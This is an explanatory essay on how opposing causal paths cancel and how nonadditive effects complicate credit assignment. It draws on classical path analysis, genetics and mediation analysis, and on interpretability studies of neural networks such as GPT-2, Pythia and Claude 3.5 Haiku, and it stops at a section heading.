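If we treat the three weights as the coordinates of a point in a cube, the points that satisfy this equation form a curved surface. A surface has no volume, so a point drawn at random from the cube will almost never land exactly on it. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that the same holds for linear systems in general.

Uhler and colleagues accept this result but show that it helps little when data are limited. In a small sample, a small correlation looks like zero, so weights in a thick layer around the surface cause the same problem as weights on it. In the three-variable system, with weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 and residual variances of 1, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is smaller than 0.1 in about one draw in nine. (In some of these draws both paths are simply weak.) The algorithm also requires other correlations to be nonzero, including those between two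 variables with the third held fixed, and each has its own surface.

Larger and denser diagrams have more surfaces, and those surfaces are more curved, so the layers around them fill more of the space. Uhler and colleagues report that the share of problematic weights can be "surprisingly large" with only ten variables, each connected to two others on average, even if the analyst can detect correlations as small as 0.01. They point out that the problem would not arise in the three-variable system if the analyst knew the causal order. The analyst could then estimate each arrow directly, with the other earlier variables held fixed. Even then, two strong paths can still cancel and leave a total effect near zero.

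Faithfulness can also fail without opposing paths. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses outcomes that follow an exclusive-or rule, such as a light with two switches, where flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, neither switch's position alone is correlated with whether the light is on.

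A second reply challenges the assumption that the weights in natural systems are drawn at random. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation may be unlikely in a randomly chosen model but is "very likely" in practice, because evolution and engineering produce control systems. For example, a thermostat turns up the heating when the weather gets colder. The cold lowers the indoor temperature directly but also raises it through the heating, and this second path exists to cancel the first. The better the thermostat works, the closer the total effect comes to zero.

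In their biological example, gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B, which compensates for changes in A. Suppressing A leaves C unchanged, so even an experiment on A alone would suggest that A has no effect on C. This argument is more persuasive than the argument from probability when a system needs to keep something stable, though it does not establish how common such systems are or how precisely their effects cancel.

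Mazaheri and colleagues propose to find the hidden arrows by experiment. Their method relies on what they call most immediate children, variables that a cause reaches by a single arrow and by no other path. Every variable that affects anything has at least one, because any longer path to one of its children must begin with another child that comes earlier in the causal order. The earliest child therefore has no second path that could cancel the arrow's effect.

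In the gene example, B is the most immediate child of A, so suppressing A must change B. The experimenter then fixes B and suppresses A again. B can no longer compensate, so C changes, which reveals the direct arrow. This gets harder with each additional compensating path. If three other genes compensated for A independently, the experimenter would have to fix all three at once to isolate the direct arrow. Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data because they had no real datasets with interventions on that scale.

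## Cancellation between paths in neural networks

Training does not prevent a unit in a neural network from raising an output along some paths and lowering it along others. A unit's net effect can be small because its paths nearly cancel or because they are all weak. Suppose two units each raise an output by 0.1, the first through ten paths of +0.01 each and the second through one path of +5 and another of −4.9. Cutting one of the first unit's paths changes the output by only 0.01, while cutting one of the second's changes it by about 5. A score based on net effect is the same for both units, so distinguishing them requires measuring each path's contribution separately.

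### A nearly silent unit

Liu and colleagues looked for a real unit of this kind in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each. They wanted a unit in the first hidden layer that was active on at least 30 per cent of the test images and mattered for the correct answer overall, but whose contribution had little to do with how active it was. The unit they chose lowers the score for "3" on images of other digits. It is also active on images of 3s, but hardly affects that score there.

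Liu and colleagues ranked this unit's 16,384 paths to the score for "3" under different baselines. They also added up the paths' positive and negative contributions separately. On images of 3s, the two totals were almost equal in size, and about as large as in cases where the unit has a strong net effect, such as when it raises the score for "9" or lowers the score for "8". The unit therefore seems to have little effect on the score for "3" because its paths offset one another.

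Some of the second-layer units also have small net effects, in some cases because strong paths through them cancel and in others because only weak paths run through them.

These totals could have been a by-product of how the method assigns credit, so Liu and colleagues checked them by experiment. They used path patching to replace the signals along all the positive paths at once with their values on a black image, then did the same for all the negative paths, and then for all 16,384 paths. They repeated this for every combination of ten image classes and ten output scores. The changes in the output closely matched the positive total, the negative total and the net contribution, respectively. The two totals also stayed much the same under all four baselines, while the net contribution varied somewhat, as expected of a small difference between two large numbers.

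Explaining this unit by its strongest path would have suggested that it raises or lowers the score for "3" on these images, depending on the path's sign. Either conclusion would have been wrong. It would have been correct but incomplete to say only that this path pushes the score in that direction.

### Edges and paths

Liu and colleagues had picked this unit because it was nearly silent, so it is weak evidence of how common cancellation is. They repeated the calculation for all 128 units in the first hidden layer and all 100 combinations of image class and output score. In 12,400 of these 12,800 cases, the unit contributed something. For each case, they calculated the cancellation ratio (gross effect divided by absolute net effect) twice, first from the unit's 128 edges into the next layer and then from its 16,384 paths.

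The ratio was about three times as large for paths as for edges. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave nearly the same distribution. The gross effects varied widely for any given net effect, so both weak paths and offsetting paths were common causes of a small net effect.

Part of this result is guaranteed, because an edge merges many paths and merging can only hide cancellation. The finding is therefore the size of the increase, and a factor of three is not large compared with chance. If the 128 paths in each edge were equally strong and had random signs, their gross effect would be about 14 times that of the edges. This comparison is rough, because in a ReLU network many paths are inactive and a few are much stronger than the rest, which would lower the chance figure. The cancellation may therefore serve no purpose and simply result from adding many signals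 of both signs, but either way it is equally misleading to someone who examines single paths.

Liu and colleagues also averaged each path's contribution over all images of a class before sorting the paths by sign. A path that contributes positively on some images and negatively on others therefore adds less to these gross effects than it would on single images.

### Image transformers and the retina

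Liu and colleagues also found cancellation in the image transformer ViT-B/16. Each of its layers has twelve attention heads, so there are 144 ways to pair a head in one layer with a head in another. For layers 1 and 5, they calculated the contributions of the paths through each pair on images of pill bottles, mailbags, tape players and convertibles. In all four classes, the positive and negative contributions were similar in size, so the net effect was small.

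A ranking by net effect would correctly place the paths through two heads below those that bypass the heads in layer 1, but it would hide the activity within the two-head paths. Identifying the strongest pair of heads would be riskier, because the pattern of contributions sometimes changes sign from one image to the next, so a general claim based on one image could be wrong. Each pair also combines a vast number of finer paths, so the analysis cannot detect cancellation within a pair. Liu and colleagues do not say what these head pairs compute.

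In the mouse retina model, 256 paths lead to each of 36 ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. The paths run through two hidden layers of 16 channels each, with the channels representing types of cell. The median cancellation ratio across the 36 cells was 6.2, with a range from 2.7 to 12.8, and inhibition made up 45 per cent of the gross effect. With a grey baseline instead of the film's average image, the median ratio was 8.2.

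In one closely examined cell, the strongest inhibitory paths went through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. The inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition shapes the burst of firing instead of holding the cell back all the time. An explanation based on the strongest excitatory path alone would be right about why the cell fires, but would overstate the drive and leave out what limits the burst.

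The model predicts the real retina's responses only moderately well. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.42, or 0.60 after correction for noise in the recordings. However, it is well established that inhibition cancels excitation in the retina. Liu and colleagues point out that the retina enhances edges because this cancellation occurs in uniform areas. Paths whose net effect is zero are easy to miss. Researchers discovered a related mechanism, which detects moving objects by suppressing responses to motion across the whole visual field, decades after edge enhancement, although it lies only two synapses further on.

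Inhibition can also determine what a unit detects. Liu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues on a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. Wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and windows in the upper part excite it, while the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it. Someone who traced only the strongest excitatory path might conclude that wheels activate the detector, which would be correct for most photographs of cars but wrong for photographs of upside-down cars.

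### Heads that lower the right answer

The evidence from language models is less systematic than the counts from digit classifiers and mostly concerns particular components. The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how this model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The right answer is Jessica, the name that occurs only once. They found a group of attention heads, the name movers, that copy this name to the output. But they also found heads, which they called negative name movers, that lower its score.

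They speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge. A language model's training loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model's first choice is right nine times out of ten and, when it is wrong, the correct token has all the remaining probability. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 99 per cent, its loss is 0.01 when that choice is right and 4.6 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.47. At 90 per cent, the losses are 0.11 and 2.3, for an average of 0.33. A head that makes an overconfident model less confident can therefore reduce the loss, even though it works against the right answer most of the time.

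Callum McDougall and colleagues looked more closely at such heads in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, these heads attend to that occurrence and lower the token's score. GPT-2 small has two main heads of this kind, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11. GPT-2 medium has similar heads, and some Pythia models show a weaker form.

The two heads in GPT-2 small also give a clear example of opposing paths from a single unit. The layer-10 head lowers the token's score directly. This leaves the layer-11 head less to suppress, so it lowers the score by less. The path from the first head through the second therefore has two inhibitory steps and raises the score. McDougall and colleagues found that this path accounts for up to half of the first head's indirect effect. Removing the first head often changes little because the second then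 suppresses the token more, which makes up for much of the lost suppression.

In the sentence about the bar, tracing the strongest positive path would lead to a name mover. This would correctly explain where the name comes from, but not why the model is no more confident in it. For the layer-10 head, the direct path gives the right sign but overstates the head's total effect.

### Units that attribution scores miss

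Cancellation can also keep researchers from finding a unit. Activation patching replaces one unit's activation with its value on a comparison prompt and records how much the output changes, which requires a separate run for every unit. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). *AtP* therefore studies attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the same effect by multiplying the change in the unit's activation by the gradient of the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every unit. Researchers can then test the highest-scoring units exactly, which reveals any that scored too high but misses those that scored too low to be selected.

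A unit can get a low score because its direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 per cent, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the score once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. They then average the absolute values of these scores and make a small correction for the unit's own layer. If the model in the example has twelve layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 1.00. The corrected average is about 0.09, which is too high but large enough for someone to notice the unit and test it.

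They tested this on Pythia-12B, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a comparison prompt about Beijing. The method recovered three neurons that the ordinary score had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so other paths must have offset most of it. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this ratio cannot show whether cancellation caused its low score.

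Strongest-path tracing compares well with unit scores here. Discarding the low-scoring units first would remove these two neurons and the strong direct paths that start from them. A search over paths could find those paths, but treating the second neuron's direct path as its whole effect would overstate that effect twelvefold.

Kramár and colleagues do not present cancellation as the main weakness of attribution patching. For attention components, most of the improvement came from fixing a different problem, which arises when an attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient is nearly zero. Cancellation also tended to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so correcting for it helped less when they averaged over many pairs.

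Later work has improved the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for changes in the gradient, for components where a diagnostic suggests that the simple estimate is unreliable. The diagnostic flagged 7 per cent of components in Pythia-410M and 19 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting only these reduced the median error by 10 and 30 per cent respectively. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit made of them will behave as expected when researchers intervene on the whole circuit at once. Even a perfect estimate would rank a unit like the silent one in the digit classifier near the bottom, because its net effect really is close to zero.

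### Negative edges in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs contain negative edges. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features for Jordan and other celebrities activate basketball features, which have positive edges to the score for "basketball" and negative edges to the score for "football". A language model's probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so lowering "football" by one point shifts the odds between the two words as much as raising "basketball" by one point. Someone who traced only the strongest path into "basketball" would correctly identify Jordan as the source of the answer but would miss the negative edges to "football".

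Neurons that respond to the same words often seem to have opposite effects on a model's output. Arora and colleagues often found such neurons when they traced how Llama 3.1 8B names state capitals. When they sorted the neurons into 16 groups with several standard clustering methods, between 14 and 20 per cent of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output score compared. Their own method, which takes account of the signs of the effects, reduced this to 0.1 per cent. These percentages count pairs of neurons and do not measure how much of their effect cancels.

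*Differential Backpack Language Models* (November 2026) describes small language models that make each prediction from a weighted sum of vectors, where each vector represents one sense of a word in the text. Unlike earlier models of this type, these allow negative weights, which made up 45 per cent of the total weight. The positive and negative weights apply to different vectors, so this figure does not measure how much of the effect cancels.

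The researchers then removed the subtraction from the trained models. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 23.5 to 350 in the smallest model and from 20.0 to 376 in the largest, which has 350 million parameters. But a model trained without negative weights from the start was only one point worse than one trained with them. The models trained with subtraction therefore relied on it, although the task hardly requires it. An explanation that kept only their positive paths would be wrong about how they work.

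### Features that are switched off

Inhibition can appear in an attribution graph as a negative edge, but it is harder to see when it turns a feature off completely, because these graphs normally show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method.

Their example comes from the companion study by Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a parallel path through a group of "can't answer" features was stronger, so the model produced an apology. The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball".

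Strongest-path tracing explains the apology reasonably well, since the "can't answer" path produced the response. For Jordan, it would find the path from his name through basketball to the answer. This explains why the model said "Basketball" and not "Tennis", but not why it answered at all.

The graph leaves this part out because it scales every edge by the activation of the feature the edge starts from, so a feature that is off contributes nothing, even when its being off matters to the answer. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has an activation of 1 for Batkin and 0 for Jordan, and that it lowers the score for naming a sport by 3. In the graph for Jordan, its contribution is 0 × (−3) = 0. If we instead use the Batkin prompt as the baseline, switching the feature off contributes (0 − 1) × (−3) = +3, which might make this the strongest path. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed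 features in a similar way, by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, but with this method the researcher must guess which comparison will matter. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one could also search for features that become active when a single other feature is removed.

Looking at many prompts at once does not solve the problem. Two features can have a large weight between them that never matters, because they are never active on the same text. To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

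V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here V is the original weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations, and E is the average over many texts. If feature *i* always switches feature *j* off, the product aᵢaⱼ is always zero, so the most effective inhibition gets an adjusted weight of zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment handles inhibition poorly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model's answer was a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features on the question about Jordan, its answer sometimes expressed uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting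 effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

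## Nonadditivity in path models

Path contributions can be added even when some of them cancel. In the system with X, A, B and Y, the contributions +0.72, −0.54 and +0.10 sum to +0.28. But when the effect of one cause or path depends on the state of another, as when fertiliser does little for a plant that has no water, the separate effects may not sum to the total. Statisticians call this nonadditivity. An analyst who wants to rank the paths must then decide what to do with the part of the effect that several of them produce jointly.

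### What Wright left in the residual

Wright studied heredity, where nonadditivity is common. An animal carries two copies of most genes, and one copy of a dominant variant can have the same effect as two. In epistasis, the effect of one gene depends on which variant of another gene the animal has.

Suppose that animals with one or two copies of a dominant variant are black (1) and animals with none are white (0). If half of all copies of the gene in the population are dominant and mating is random, a quarter of the animals have no dominant copy, half have one and a quarter have two. The best-fitting straight line adds 0.5 per dominant copy and accounts for two thirds of the variance in colour. The other third goes into the residual, even though colour is entirely hereditary. If nine in ten copies were dominant, the best-fitting line would account for only 18 per cent.

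When Wright extended his diagram of Burks's families back a generation in 1931, he also changed what he meant by heredity. He had previously counted everything a child inherited, however the genes combined, but now he counted only the sum of separate gene contributions that best approximated the outcome. He put the rest into a residual factor, which he described as a mixture of dominance and epistasis, unmeasured environment, and nonadditive interactions between heredity and environment. He said his data could not separate these.

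Wright thought the first definition gave a maximum estimate of the genetic factor and the second a minimum, and the difference was large. In the simpler diagram, heredity had a weight of about 0.90, which is about 0.81 when squared. *Missing compared to what?* (2018), a review of research on genes and culture, gives his estimate of heritability from Burks's data as 0.50. It also reports that a group led by the geneticist Newton Morton later got 0.75 from a larger collection of IQ correlations that included Burks's.

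Wright had too few equations to solve for his unknowns, so he also assumed that the ratio of the residual's weight to the genotype's was the same in parents as in children. He explained that he would expect this if the residual were largely dominance and epistasis. His other coefficients therefore depended partly on a guess about what made up the residual, which he could not separate into its parts.

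In *Sense and Nonsense in Genetic Epidemiology*, Heath, Martin and Eaves (1984) thought that researchers could separate dominance from gene interaction in humans, but only with enormous samples.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought better estimates would not solve the problem. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), he commented on two articles by Morton and his colleagues. He agreed with their warning that we cannot infer from a trait's heritability how far treatment or a new environment could change it. But he traced the confusion to "the entire system of analysis of causes through linear models", including path analysis, which Morton's group was still using.

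Lewontin argued that if two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. He thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

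Researchers usually avoid this problem by studying differences instead. They divide the variance of height in a population into shares for genes, environment and their interaction. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, because the shares depend on which genes and environments are common in that population.

An invented example shows how much they can depend on this. One variety of a plant grows to 10 cm everywhere. Another grows to 10 cm in cool places and 20 cm in warm ones. The two varieties are equally common and equally likely to grow in a warm place.

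| Plants in warm places | Variance due to variety | Due to temperature | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Each variety responds to temperature the same way in all three rows. If every plant grew in a warm place, variety would account for all the variance, but a gardener could remove the difference between varieties by cooling the plants.

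Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. When half of the plants are in warm places, the variance of height is 18.75. Moving all of them to warm places makes temperature constant but raises the variance to 25. Lewontin made this point against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had described genetic variance as what would be left if the environment were held constant.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction instead, a record of what each genotype produces in each environment. The four heights in the plant example are a norm of reaction. Such records were rare, and for complex human traits they were impossible to get, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky had measured the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Survival varied with temperature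 for most of the chromosomes, and many of the survival curves crossed, so which chromosome was better depended on the temperature.

Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance can estimate causal relations if the effects add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so it doesn't matter which environments are common. But he rejected the usual reasons for assuming that effects add. One was that an additive model is a good first approximation, as a straight line is to a curve over a short distance. He replied that this justifies the model only near the population average, and the dispute was about whether it applied elsewhere. Another was that researchers often find only a small interaction. This is weak evidence, as the bottom row of the table shows. The interaction there accounts for 9 per cent of the variance because few plants grow in cool places,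 although the effect of temperature depends completely on the variety.

His argument is more convincing against dividing up an outcome than against measuring causes. Suppose a plant of the responsive variety grew to 20 cm in a warm place. It would have grown to only 10 cm if it had been the other variety, if it had been in a cool place, or both. Each cause therefore made a definite difference of 10 cm. These differences add up to 20 cm, but together the causes made the plant only 10 cm taller.

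### The exchange of 1983

Later in 1974, *Path analysis of family resemblance in the presence of gene environment interaction*, by D. C. Rao and Morton, was much more reassuring about additive models. It concluded that an additive model was enough to show the main features of inheritance even when genes and environment interacted, without exaggerating heritability or the effect of the common environment.

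In *Path analysis in genetic epidemiology* (1983), the mathematician Samuel Karlin and two colleagues criticised this whole style of research. They objected that the models assumed linear, additive relations and normally distributed variables. They preferred to explore family data with many displays and comparisons, without first committing to a model. Robert Cloninger, Rao, Morton and two others published a defence in the same volume of the *American Journal of Human Genetics*.

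Wright wrote a separate reply, taking much the same position as he had against Niles sixty years earlier. He granted that correlations can count against a causal diagram but cannot generate one. This does little to answer the objection about additivity, because an additive model can fit the correlations even when the effects don't add.

The critics' alternative was to assume no causal model, which avoids the additivity assumption but leaves a researcher unable to say how large the effect of any cause is.

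Work from the next few years gave the critics some support. *An extension of path analysis revisited* (1984) examined a popular path model of how spouses come to resemble each other. Applied to ordinary families, the model implied that some people choose a partner only by group membership, others choose only by the trait itself, and nobody considers both. Few users of the model would have knowingly made that assumption.

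*Path analysis under generalized marital resemblance* (1989), which Rao co-wrote, tested the same model on simulated families. When the analysis left out an interaction between genotype and family environment, it overestimated heritability. This contradicts the 1974 reassurance, at least for the simulated families. In another test, the analysis ignored the influence of genes on the measure of the environment. It then underestimated heritability and overestimated cultural inheritance, but the sum of the two estimates did not change, so checking only the sum would not have revealed the error.

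### A coefficient of zero

Freedman's parabola, Y = X² with X spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows how badly a path coefficient can mislead when relations are curved. The best-fitting line is flat:

Y = 1/3 + 0 × X

The path coefficient from X to Y is zero. X determines Y exactly, but the analysis attributes all of the variance to the residual, X² − 1/3.

Wright's algebra requires the residual to be uncorrelated with X. The example meets this condition because Y is equally high on both sides of zero, and the product-and-sum rule correctly gives a correlation of zero between X and Y. But the residual is not independent of X. If an experimenter moved X from 0 to 1, Y would rise by 1, and the whole change would appear in the residual, which is supposed to represent other causes.

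One might still read the coefficient as the average change in Y per unit of X. This works for the parabola, which falls on the left as steeply as it rises on the right. Freedman gave a second example in which it fails:

Y = X³ − 3X/5

The fitted slope is again zero, yet Y rises from −0.4 at X = −1 to +0.4 at X = 1, an average of 0.4 per unit.

Defenders of path analysis have pointed out that transforming the variables can sometimes make curved relations linear. Someone who suspects a parabola can use X² in place of X and get a perfect fit. If Y is the product of two causes that are always positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But logarithms don't help if a cause can be zero. And if one chromosome is better for fruit flies at low temperatures and another at high temperatures, no order-preserving rescaling of survival can make their lines of survival against temperature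 parallel.

### Direct and indirect effects without straight lines

In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects without assuming linear equations. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed this work further in 2001. These definitions compare what would happen under different values of the variables, so they apply to any equations.

Suppose that X changes from 0 to 1 and affects Y both directly and through a mediator M. Let M(0) and M(1) be the values that M takes when X is 0 and 1, and let Y(x, m) be the value of Y when X is x and M is m. The total effect is

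Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the natural direct effect, we change X but keep M at the value it would have had without the change:

Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the natural indirect effect, we keep X at 0 along the direct arrow but let M change as if X had become 1:

Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Pearl compared the direct effect with the legal idea of discrimination, which depends on whether an employer would have treated a candidate differently had the candidate been of another sex but otherwise the same. In a natural direct effect, each person's mediator M stays at the value it would have had for that person. In a controlled direct effect, the researcher sets M to the same value for everyone.

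In a linear system these definitions agree with Wright's. If M = aX and Y = c′X + bM, the natural direct effect is c′ and the natural indirect effect is ab. They add up to the total effect, c′ + ab.

Now let M = X and Y = X × M. Imagine a key that closes one switch directly and also sends a signal that closes a second switch on the same wire. A motor runs only when both switches are closed. These are the possible values of Y:

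| | M = 0 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 along the direct arrow | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 along the direct arrow | 0 | 1 |

Turning the key changes Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. Measured from the old state, the direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0, because the second switch is still open. The indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0, because the first switch is open.

We can also measure the effect of changing each path when the other is already in its new state. The direct effect is then Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 1 and the indirect effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 1, so the two effects now sum to 2.

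To get the right total, we have to change the paths one after the other. If X changes along the direct arrow first, that step contributes 0 and the change through M contributes 1. If the change through M comes first, it contributes 0 and the direct arrow contributes 1. Each order measures one effect from the old state and the other from the new, and both orders give the right total. But the strongest path is the indirect one in the first order and the direct one in the second.

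Our split of the contraceptive pill's effect on thrombosis also depended on the order of the changes. The pill lowered the average risk from 11 to 6 in 10,000, which we split into −9 for preventing pregnancies and +4 for the chemical. We first removed the pregnancies, which lowered the risk from 11 to 2, and then added the chemical, which raised it to 6. If we add the chemical first, half of the women are both pregnant and exposed to it. If their risk is 24, which is the ordinary risk of 2 plus 18 for pregnancy and 4 for the chemical, the contributions are still +4 and −9. But if the chemical is more dangerous in pregnancy and their risk is 40, the average risk first rises from 11 to 23 and then falls to 6, so the chemical contributes +12 and preventing pregnancies −17. If the pill always works, we can't learn the true risk from a survey, because no woman on the pill would be pregnant.

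### What an experiment cannot show

Natural effects can be impossible to measure even when experimenters control both X and M. Suppose that a drug raises the level of a hormone, so that all patients have a high level with the drug but only half do without it. Half of the patients with both the drug and a high level recover, and nobody else does. The total effect of the drug is therefore to raise the recovery rate from zero to 50 per cent.

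The natural direct effect depends on which patients recover. If they are the patients whose hormone level would have been high without the drug, the drug would have cured them without changing the hormone, and the whole effect is direct. If they are the other half, the drug cured them only by raising the hormone, and the whole effect is indirect. Trials that give each patient one combination of drug and hormone level produce the same results in both cases. Measuring the hormone before treatment would help distinguish the two cases only if the level would have stayed the same without the drug.

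Researchers usually fill the gap with an assumption. They suppose that, among patients who are alike in what they have measured, the hormone level a patient would have had without the drug is unrelated to how that patient would respond under the drug at any given level. If nothing else confounds the relations among drug, hormone and recovery, the average natural direct effect is

Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] × P(M = m | X = 0)

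Here E is an average and P is a probability. The formula weights the difference the drug makes at each hormone level by how common that level is without the drug. In the example it gives 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would make half of the effect direct. This value lies between the two possible answers and is wrong in both cases described.

Natural effects are therefore clearly better than path coefficients as definitions, but they can be harder to estimate. Freedman had asked what experiment would measure a direct effect. An experiment that sets both the treatment and the mediator would measure a controlled direct effect, but measuring a natural one would require observing the same patient with and without the drug at the same moment.

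### A four-way split

In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed to report the interaction separately instead of assigning it to the direct or indirect effect. His method divides the total effect into four parts. Suppose that M = 1 + X and

Y = X + 5M + 3XM

When X rises from 0 to 1, M rises from 1 to 2 and Y rises from 5 to 17, so the total effect is 12. With M = 0 as the reference level, the parts are:

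| Part | How it arises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | X acts with M fixed at 0 | 1 |
| Reference interaction | X acts together with the M that was already there | 3 |
| Mediated interaction | X acts together with the M that it adds | 3 |
| Pure indirect effect | The added M acts without the direct change in X | 5 |

The natural direct effect from the old state is 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 3 + 5 = 8 for the indirect effect. If we change M first instead, the indirect effect is 5 and the direct effect is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The mediated interaction is counted in the effect of whichever path changes last, and here it is large enough to change which path is stronger. Reporting it separately shows that the ranking depends on the order of the changes.

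For Y = X × M, the mediated interaction is 1 and the other three parts are 0. This describes the key and the motor well, since the motor runs only because the key does both things.

The split still depends on the reference level chosen for M. If we choose M = 1, the controlled direct effect becomes 4 and the reference interaction becomes 0. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect stay the same, because they depend on how much M changes and not on the reference level.

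### Several mediators

A path-specific effect is the effect of changing X along some paths while the others carry its old value. With one mediator there are only two paths, but with more mediators a path can split partway, which creates a new difficulty.

Suppose exercise lowers a person's weight, weight affects blood pressure, and weight and blood pressure both affect the risk of heart disease. A researcher wants to know how much exercise lowers the risk through weight, excluding weight's effect on blood pressure. The person's weight would have to take its new value for its direct effect on the risk and its old value for its effect on blood pressure, but a person can't have both weights at once.

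In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl worked out when this makes a path-specific effect impossible to identify, assuming that the diagram is correct and has no unmeasured common causes. This happens when a path from X reaches a variable and then divides, and the researcher wants to include one branch and exclude another. They called such a variable a recanting witness because it has to take a different value for each branch. Even data from experiments on every variable are not enough in general, for much the same reason as in the drug example.

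The researcher can avoid the problem by asking only for the effect through weight by all routes, including blood pressure. This effect does not require two values of weight at once, and the researcher can identify it from data under the assumptions that suffice for a single mediator. However, it does not separate the two paths.

Even when researchers can identify every path-specific effect, they may have many ways to add them up. Rhian Daniel and colleagues counted these in 2015. If X affects M₁ and M₂, M₁ affects M₂, and all three affect Y, there are four paths:

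- X→Y
- X→M₁→Y
- X→M₂→Y
- X→M₁→M₂→Y

We can change the four paths from old to new one at a time, in any of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In each order, the paths' contributions sum exactly to the total effect. A chain of this kind with three mediators has 8 paths and 40,320 orders, and one with k mediators has 2ᵏ paths and (2ᵏ)! orders. If the system is linear, every order gives the same contributions. Otherwise, a path's contribution can depend on which other paths have already changed, so with four paths, each contribution can take up to eight values.

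Suppose the key in the earlier example closes three switches on the same wire, one directly and the other two by separate signals. The three paths can be taken in six orders. In every order, the first two paths contribute 0 and the last contributes 1. Each path is the strongest in two of the six orders, and all six decompositions satisfy completeness.

### When every equation is known

Someone who knows every equation and can run the system at will avoids many of these difficulties. Wright could then have calculated how much of his residual came from dominance and how much from heredity and environment acting together. Lewontin's norms of reaction would require only one run for each combination of genotype and environment. We could give the same simulated patient the drug while keeping the hormone at its earlier value to find out whether the effect was direct. We could use a person's new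 weight in the equation for heart disease and the old weight in the equation for blood pressure. Path patching does this in a neural network. The recanting witness problem therefore comes from limited data, as does the need for the enormous samples that Heath and colleagues asked for.

Even when we know the equations, we still have to choose an order. In the key example, we know everything about the motor and its two switches, but the direct path contributes either 0 or 1 depending on the order. We also have to choose the reference level in VanderWeele's split and the population over which we average. The population matters because the shares of variance in the plant example changed even though both varieties responded to temperature exactly as before. Computing every case can also become a practical problem, since twenty paths, each with an old and a new state, have more than a million combinations.

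A common way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them, as Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In the example with two switches, this gives each path a contribution of one half. The integral in Complete Path Contribution gives the same result, because the derivative along each path rises steadily from 0 to 1. The two halves sum to the total effect and treat the paths equally, which is a sensible way to divide credit. But they don't predict the effect of cutting one path, because the motor would then stop rather than run at half strength.

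## Interacting paths in neural networks

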